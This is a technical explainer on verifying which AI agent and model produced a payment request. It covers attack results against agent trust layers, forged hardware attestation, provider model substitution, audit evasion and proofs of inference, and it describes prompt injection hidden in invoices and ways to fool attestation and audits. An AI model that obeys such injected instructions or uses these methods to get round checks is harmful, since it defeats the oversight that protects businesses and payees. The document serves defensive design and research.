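| Certificate from an untrusted issuer | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Finished transaction submitted again | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
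| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Model replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool replaced | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Partner orders an unauthorized change to records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Issuer certifies another organisation's agent | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
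| System prompt replaced | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **43** | **49** | **61** | **76** | **84** |

The first column is above zero because the models refused some requests on their own. For instance, with no date check, attacks using an expired certificate still failed 54% of the time because the model declined to hand over the record. Once the trust layer checked certificates, all three certificate attacks failed every time.

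Replacing the model shows the need for attestation most clearly. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the agent's normal job, so it had nothing to refuse. The key and certificate were still correct, and the identity and trust layers stopped none of the trials, while the attestation layer stopped all of them. Attestation also raised the share of trials stopped from 81% to 100% for replaced tools and from 27% to 100% for replaced system prompts.

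The policy layer helped less consistently. Its rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number in the database write, and some models left the number out. The average rate for prompt injection stayed at about 52% throughout because no layer addressed it, but results varied widely between models. Two of the five never stopped the injection, while another stopped it 93% of the time.

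The overall rise from 43% to 84% depends heavily on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose, because each counts equally. They ran three attacks (expired certificate, wrong issuer, replaced prompt) only without defences and with the layer that stops them, and inferred the results in the other columns. For the remaining 11, the average rose from 40% to 80%. They treat differences of 10 to 25 points, such as the fall from 96% to 81% for bulk exports, as noise when there is no obvious cause. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

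Normal work hardly suffered. The agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without the checks and 92% with them.

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop. Verifying signatures and certificates took 151 of these, and the policy check with its log entry took about 24. Attestation took only 0.2 microseconds because it compared a few values in memory and didn't hash the prompt. A system that used hardware evidence would have to verify at least one more signature each time it checked that evidence, and hash the weights at startup.

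All eight organisations in the simulation ran in a single process. Signatures never crossed a network, so the experiment didn't test whether someone could intercept one or use a certificate without its key. The attestation layer read the agent's configuration from the same process and compared it with stored values. Its 100% result therefore shows that the checkpoint applied the comparison every time, but not that the comparison would catch a dishonest host that runs one model and reports another.

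The comparison was also weaker than checking a hash of the weights. Outsiders can use GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku only through a provider's service, so the testbed can only have compared their names. It identified the approved tool by its module and function name, so it wouldn't detect a change to the function's code.

Nguyen and Husain's design also differs from the payment gateway in which agent it checks. When a request crossed between organisations, the receiving organisation attested its own agent, but the payment service needs evidence about the sender's. A software package they released separately does check the sender's agent. The sender's issuer writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what is running now. However, the sender's own machine still produces that report, and the attack results don't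 come from this package.

Even so, this kind of check would catch the engineer who forgot to switch the model back, because nobody in that case is trying to deceive the gateway. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware-backed evidence for hosts that might lie.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken that hardware in 2025 and 2026. Some of the attacks produce false evidence that carries a valid signature:

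- In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail. They extracted the keys with which fully updated Intel machines sign their evidence, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work outside the protected environment.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a way to forge evidence for AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone.
- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, showed that someone with brief physical access to a server can make a rogue machine pass Intel TDX attestation as a trusted one.
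- *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, does the same to AMD SEV-SNP without physical access. A malicious virtual machine's evidence matched that of a harmless one.

With any of these, a dishonest host could get a certificate for the accounts agent while running any model. The issuer would find nothing wrong, because the manufacturer's signature would be genuine.

Other attacks read secrets out of a real protected environment. *SKYFALL* leaks data from AMD's confidential virtual machines, and according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. An attacker who stole the agent's signing key this way could sign payments from any machine, using a certificate issued for the approved model.

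Most outsiders couldn't carry out these attacks. Mior requires control of the server's virtualisation software and its firmware, and the team tested it on only one processor. The Hacker News reports that AMD issued firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall in August 2026, and planned to give server makers further updates in November and December. Servers stay exposed until their operators install the fixes, so an issuer should also require a minimum firmware version, though this won't help if the attacker can forge the version too.

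Physical attacks are likely to remain possible. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), stating that it plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is a problem for customers who buy the hardware to protect themselves from a data centre's operator, who has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention the risk of rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

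Evidence can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could check a legitimate server's evidence and still send its data to a malicious server. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. However, *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that designs that tie the evidence to the server's certificate can resist this attack.

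Relayed evidence is less useful against the payment gateway because it contains the hash of the real agent's public key, and the attacker doesn't have the matching private key. But the evidence doesn't show whose machine produced it. An attacker with a copy of the approved software could run it on a rented genuine machine and feed it false invoices. The measurement would still be correct, so the issuer has to confirm separately that the machine belongs to buyer.example.

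*TEE Anchor* addresses this by having an organisation vouch for its own machines. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested that owners might endorse only the devices they own, because physical possession makes many attacks possible. Vouching in this way keeps out strangers' machines, but it gives the payment service little protection against buyer.example's own administrators, who can reach the machines the company has vouched for.

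### When another company runs the model

So far the accounts agent has had its own copy of the weights. Many agents instead send their text to a model provider and receive the answer over the network. The runtime can then attest its own code, the address of the service it calls and the name of the model it requests, but it can't measure the weights on the provider's computers.

The provider's TLS certificate shows that the answer came from the provider's domain, but not which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, and that an attacker could tamper with the output in transit. It adds that trying to detect this from the output alone is unreliable. So even perfect evidence about the runtime shows the payment service only that an approved program requested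 a named model from a named provider.

The provider can close part of this gap by attesting its own servers. The accounts agent's runtime would check the provider's evidence before sending an invoice, and stop if the evidence didn't match. Because the issuer has measured the runtime, it knows that the runtime always makes this check. The payment service then relies on two sets of hardware and two lists of approved values, and a mistake in any of them could let the wrong model through.

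Several companies offer the necessary hardware protection, mainly to keep customers' data private. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among the smaller providers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere has added confidential computing to a product that serves each customer separately, and plans to publish the serving software so auditors can examine it. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI introduced its version on 29 September 2026 and announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November.

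Miller describes how an outsider can check such a service. The provider publishes its source code and the fingerprints of the finished programs, and the hardware signs evidence of what is running. Public logs preserve both, so an auditor can later work out which code ran on a given day. A reseller can pass encrypted prompts to the provider without reading them.

Evidence about the serving code doesn't necessarily identify the model. If the code loads whatever weights file the operator supplies, its measurement is the same for every model. To identify the model, the code has to hash the weights it loads and include the hash in the evidence. A provider could do this while revealing practically nothing about the weights. The customer still couldn't inspect the model, but could confirm that today's payments come from the same weights it tested last month.

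Attested services are still a small part of the market. Miller estimates that they handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that pass through the routing service OpenRouter each day. They also aren't automatically safer. After a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for their use, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only hardware-protected inference.

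If the provider offers no attestation, the buyer should record the model's name as the provider's claim, not as a verified fact.

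## Linking one particular output to a model

Attestation is evidence about a machine, and a machine that runs the approved model can still send a payment the model never proposed. To link the 480-euro payment itself to the model, someone has to show two things:

```
1.  y = M(x, r)
2.  request = build(y)
```

M is the approved model, identified by a hash of its weights. x is everything the model received, including the system prompt and the invoice. r is the random seed and the other sampling settings, which matter because most services choose each piece of text partly at random. y is the model's output, and `build` is the fixed rule the runtime uses to turn an output into a request.

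The claim requires evidence both that the model produced the output y and that the runtime copied y faithfully into the request. Suppose someone proves that the model proposed paying Lindgren Paper 480.00 euros, but the runtime writes 4800.00 into the body and has it signed. The gateway then receives a valid signature, a correct digest and a genuine proof, but the proof is about a different amount. If the payment service has evidence only that the runtime copied y faithfully, a clerk or a cheaper model may have written y.

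The second half is often easy to check. If the model writes the JSON body itself, the gateway can hash that part of y and compare the result with the signed content digest. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general method. A public document lists the agent's model and the hashes of the programs that build its prompts and parse its replies. The verifier checks the evidence for a reply, then accepts an action only if it matches what the listed parser extracts from that reply.

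A dishonest runtime could also run the model with many seeds and submit only the reply it likes, so someone else should choose the seed. Or it could attach an old proof to a new payment, which Grigor and colleagues acknowledge their scheme doesn't prevent. The gateway could prevent this reuse by issuing a nonce and requiring the proof to show that the nonce was part of x.

The methods for proving the first half differ mainly in whom the payment service must trust. Provider signatures and TLS proofs protect the service from the company that runs the agent. The other methods can also expose a provider that uses the wrong model.

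### Responses signed by the provider

The model's provider can sign each answer with its own key. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a design in which the provider adds a signed object to its usual JSON reply, containing a hash of the request and a hash of the response. The accounts agent's runtime doesn't have the provider's key, so neither a clerk nor an engineer can forge a signed reply. Replies normally include the model's name, so the provider's signature covers that too.

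Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. Leaving out some labels, the provider then computes a chain of hashes and signs the last one:

```
chain(0) = H(request)
chain(i) = H( chain(i-1) || H(i || piece i) )
```

If the model wrote "Pay 480.00 euros, but only after the paper arrives", the runtime couldn't drop the condition without changing the final hash.

Checking a simple signed response took about 0.5 milliseconds in Guan's tests, which used a simulated provider on a single computer. The payment service still has to trust the provider, because the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a receipt comes from the party that might be cheating.

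A model's output can also carry a signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the fact that a model's log-probabilities, the scores behind its choice of words, lie on an ellipse particular to that model. The paper compares this ellipse to the secret key of a message authentication code such as HMAC. The gateway would therefore need the ellipse to check an output, and few services would want to share it.

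### Proofs of a TLS session

The provider doesn't have to cooperate if the runtime can prove what the provider sent over TLS. An ordinary TLS connection doesn't give the runtime that proof, because the client and server share the keys that authenticate the data. The runtime, as the client, could use those keys to forge a reply.

The TLSNotary protocol brings in a third party, the notary, to hold part of the client's secret. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, explain that it relies on secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate with secrets they don't reveal to each other. For the payment it works like this:

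1. The runtime and the notary open a connection to the provider together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The runtime sends the invoice and receives the reply. The notary can't read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the transcript without revealing it.
4. The runtime shows the gateway the parts it needs, such as the reply but not the account's access key. The gateway checks them against the notary's signature.

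Grigor and colleagues measured the delay with commercial models. A short GPT-4o request took 2.2 seconds directly and 3.3 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the time with a notary had risen to 7.3 seconds, because each request includes all the earlier messages. The delay depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, which a long invoice and system prompt could easily exceed.

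The payment service must trust both the notary and the provider. A notary that colluded with the company could sign a conversation that never took place. Even an honest notary can show only that the provider's server returned y, not which model wrote it.

### Running the model again

A second party with the same weights can give the model the same x and r and compare the answers. The difficulty is that two honest computers may not get the same answer. Models commonly use a 16-bit number format called bf16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits. If a computer rounds to bf16 after every addition, the order matters:

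```
(256 + 1) + 1 = 256
256 + (1 + 1) = 258
```

Real systems usually keep more digits while adding, but smaller differences of this kind remain. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

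There are two ways to deal with this. *EigenAI* (2026) removes the sources of variation so that every run produces identical bits, and an equality check settles any dispute. *TAO* (2025) allows each operation a small error. If two parties' results differ by more than that, they narrow the dispute to a single operation, and an adjudicator checks only that one.

Karvonen and colleagues also tolerate small errors, but they look at the tokens. The provider and the checker use the same seed. Common software picks each token by adding random noise *g*, fixed by the seed, to the model's score *l* for every possible token and taking the highest total. The checker measures how far the token it received falls short of the one it would have picked:

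```
gap = (l[own] + T*g[own]) - (l[received] + T*g[received])
```

T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. The gap is zero if the tokens agree and small if rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens won. If the provider sent "4800" where the checker clearly gets "480", the gap is large.

More than 98% of tokens matched in the tests. But if each token has an independent 2% chance of differing, 55% of 40-token replies from the approved model contain at least one mismatch, so the checker can't reject every reply that has one. With 300 tokens, the method separated the approved model from a version compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

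A payment proposal of about 40 tokens is too short to show whether a compressed model wrote it instead of the approved one. But if both models would have written the same proposal, the difference doesn't affect this payment.

Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it because the checker can process the whole reply at once, often three to five times as fast. The checker needs the weights, the complete input and the seed, and Song points out that customers of closed models have none of these. The checker also sees the invoice, and the payment service has to trust its verdict. *VeriLLM* (2025) spreads that trust over a randomly chosen committee, although an attacker who controls part of the network may occasionally control a committee.

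### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

The checker can also compare activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Storing the final layer's activations for Llama-3.1-8B would take 8,192 bytes per token. *TOPLOC* (2025) instead stores a compact record of the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through the model and compares the activations with this record, allowing for rounding differences.

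The newer fingerprint by Karvonen and colleagues multiplies the activations *a* by a random matrix *P* that both sides know. This squeezes thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances:

```
f = P*a          distance = || f(provider) - f(checker) ||
```

It detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from just 2 tokens. On the hardest test, with different graphics processors on the two sides, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that TOPLOC reached with 32.

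A fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, which someone else may have written. A clerk could type "pay 48,000 euros", run the sentence through the approved model as if it were the model's own reply, and record the activations. A checker who ran the same text through the model would get a perfect match. Fingerprints work better against a provider that wants to save money, because it would have to run the full model anyway to produce them.

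### Testing a service for substituted models

Customers who suspect a provider of using a cheaper model can test the service from outside. The suspicion is reasonable because, in a study cited by *One Token Is Enough* (2026), 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights.

The hard case is a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. The newest test, *API-TAIL* (2026) from TokenRhythm Technologies, sends 200 requests and uses a local copy of the advertised model to score each reply:

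```
z = (total surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

Surprise is high when a reply contains tokens that the advertised model would rarely choose. Honest providers use different temperatures and hidden prompts, which shift all the scores together. The test first adjusts for this shift, then counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

On 26 honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider swapped 10% of its replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught none of the 10% substitutions in the same comparison. With ordinary user settings, however, API-TAIL never detected the swap when 10% of replies came from one deployment of the previous Qwen release,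 even with 400 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

These tests judge a service, and they can't certify a single payment. Imagine 1,000 services, of which 200 secretly swap 10% of their replies. A test that catches 69% of the cheats and almost never accuses an honest service would pass about 860 of them, including 62 cheats. The chance that a given reply from a service that passed came from a substitute is then

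```
62/860 x 10% = 0.7%
```

The test is useful because a pass lowers the chance that a reply came from a substitute model from 2% to 0.7%. But the 0.7% applies equally to every reply from the services that pass, including those that did come from a substitute. A failed test doesn't show which model was behind a particular payment either, since 90% of a cheating service's replies still come from the right model.

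A provider might also recognise the test requests and answer only those honestly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this kind of evasion.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, a provider can show that y came from a particular set of weights without revealing them, and the gateway can check this without running the model. An old trick for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, gives an idea of how that is possible. To check that A·B = C, choose a random vector v and test whether

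```
A*(B*v) = C*v
```

Computing A·B the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications for 5,000 by 5,000 matrices. The test takes 75 million, and a wrong C almost never passes. Proof systems apply related random checks to the whole model and use hashes to tie those checks to one set of weights.

These proofs have become much faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or 0.023 seconds per token. The proof costs 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices, which depend on a seed the provider doesn't control.

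Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model with 400.7 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one processor, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 9 seconds of processor time. By default, each proof covers only one output token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

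Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that every computer gets the same result. This changes the model slightly. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The company would therefore have to test and approve the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve it.

Song wants to avoid this by proving things about the ordinary model as it runs. The provider commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for rounding. If a fraction *s* of the work is wrong and the proof samples *k* parts, the chance of catching it is

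```
1 - (1 - s)^k
```

This works well against a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout. It is poorly suited to the payment, because by default Song's system accepts a reply if fewer than half of its tokens break the sampling rule, and changing "480" to "4800" may alter only one token in 40. Song states that the system isn't meant to catch such small changes. It is also still slow, at 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

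### Proving what the runtime did

A similar proof can cover the second half of the claim. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called BAID that proves which program an agent runs. The program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that it executed a given program correctly. The agent's identity is a hash of the program, so a runtime modified to turn 480 into 4,800 would have a different identity.

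BAID first proves that the operator's face matches the registered owner's and that the agent's settings match a record on a blockchain. It then produces a proof for each turn of the conversation, and each proof also verifies the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder a turn. On an Apple M1 computer, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to make and 14 to 93 milliseconds to check. A three-turn task took 163 seconds in total.

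The model runs outside this virtual machine, and its reply is brought in with a proof of the TLS session. BAID therefore shows that the registered program correctly processed what the provider sent, but the payment service still has to trust the provider about which model produced the reply. A proof of inference could remove the need for that trust, but the company would have to pay for it as well as for BAID's proof.

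### What the evidence costs

| Method | Tested on | Time or cost | Accuracy | What the payment service must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature (Guan) | Simulated provider | 0.5 ms to check | As good as the signature | The provider |
| TLS session proof (Grigor and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 1.1 s extra for the first message, 5.1 s for the 32nd | As good as the notary | The provider and the notary |
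| Recomputation (Karvonen and colleagues) | Models of 8 to 30 billion parameters | One pass over the finished text | Finds 4-bit compression within 300 tokens | The checker |
| Activation fingerprint (Karvonen and colleagues) | The same models | One pass, plus up to about 7 bytes per token | Finds 4-bit compression within 2 tokens | The checker, and that the model wrote the text |
| Statistical test (*API-TAIL*) | Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 200 requests, under $0.16 in fees | At most 6.9% false alarms; catches 10% substitution 0 to 100% of the time | That the provider treats tests like other requests |
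| Exact proof (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s to make, 19 s to check | Cryptographic | The proof software |
| Proof that hides the weights (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens | Cryptographic, for one token by default | The proof software |
| Proof of the runtime (Lin and colleagues) | The agent's program, without the model | 15 to 40 s per proof, under 0.1 s to check | Cryptographic | The provider and the proof software |

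If the payment service trusts the model's provider, a signed response is the best of these options, because it is fast and works for a single payment. If the provider doesn't sign its responses, a TLS proof is a reasonable substitute. It takes an extra second or two, which hardly matters for an invoice.

An exact proof is worth considering if the service doesn't trust the provider. It costs six cents, which is little for a 480-euro payment. Making the proof takes longer than the request's 60-second lifetime, so the agent has to finish it before signing. The proof is also 135 megabytes, far above the gateway's 64-kilobyte limit, but the agent could upload it separately and include its hash in the signed request.

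### Genuine output, bad payment

Even a perfect proof that y = M(x, r) doesn't show that the input x was harmless. If the model follows instructions hidden in an invoice, the proof is still valid. Without forging anything, the clerk can use the same weakness by typing "propose a payment of 48,000 euros to this account" into the model's input.

The payment service can make this harder by requiring the approved system prompt and an invoice signed by the supplier. That would stop the clerk from inventing an invoice, but a supplier could still hide instructions in a real one. Keeping x also helps, because an investigator can then find the instructions that misled the model. The investigator couldn't recover them from a zero-knowledge proof that hides the input.

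The proof also doesn't show that y was a sensible answer. If the model misreads the decimal comma in "480,00", the proof still correctly confirms that the mistaken output came from the model.
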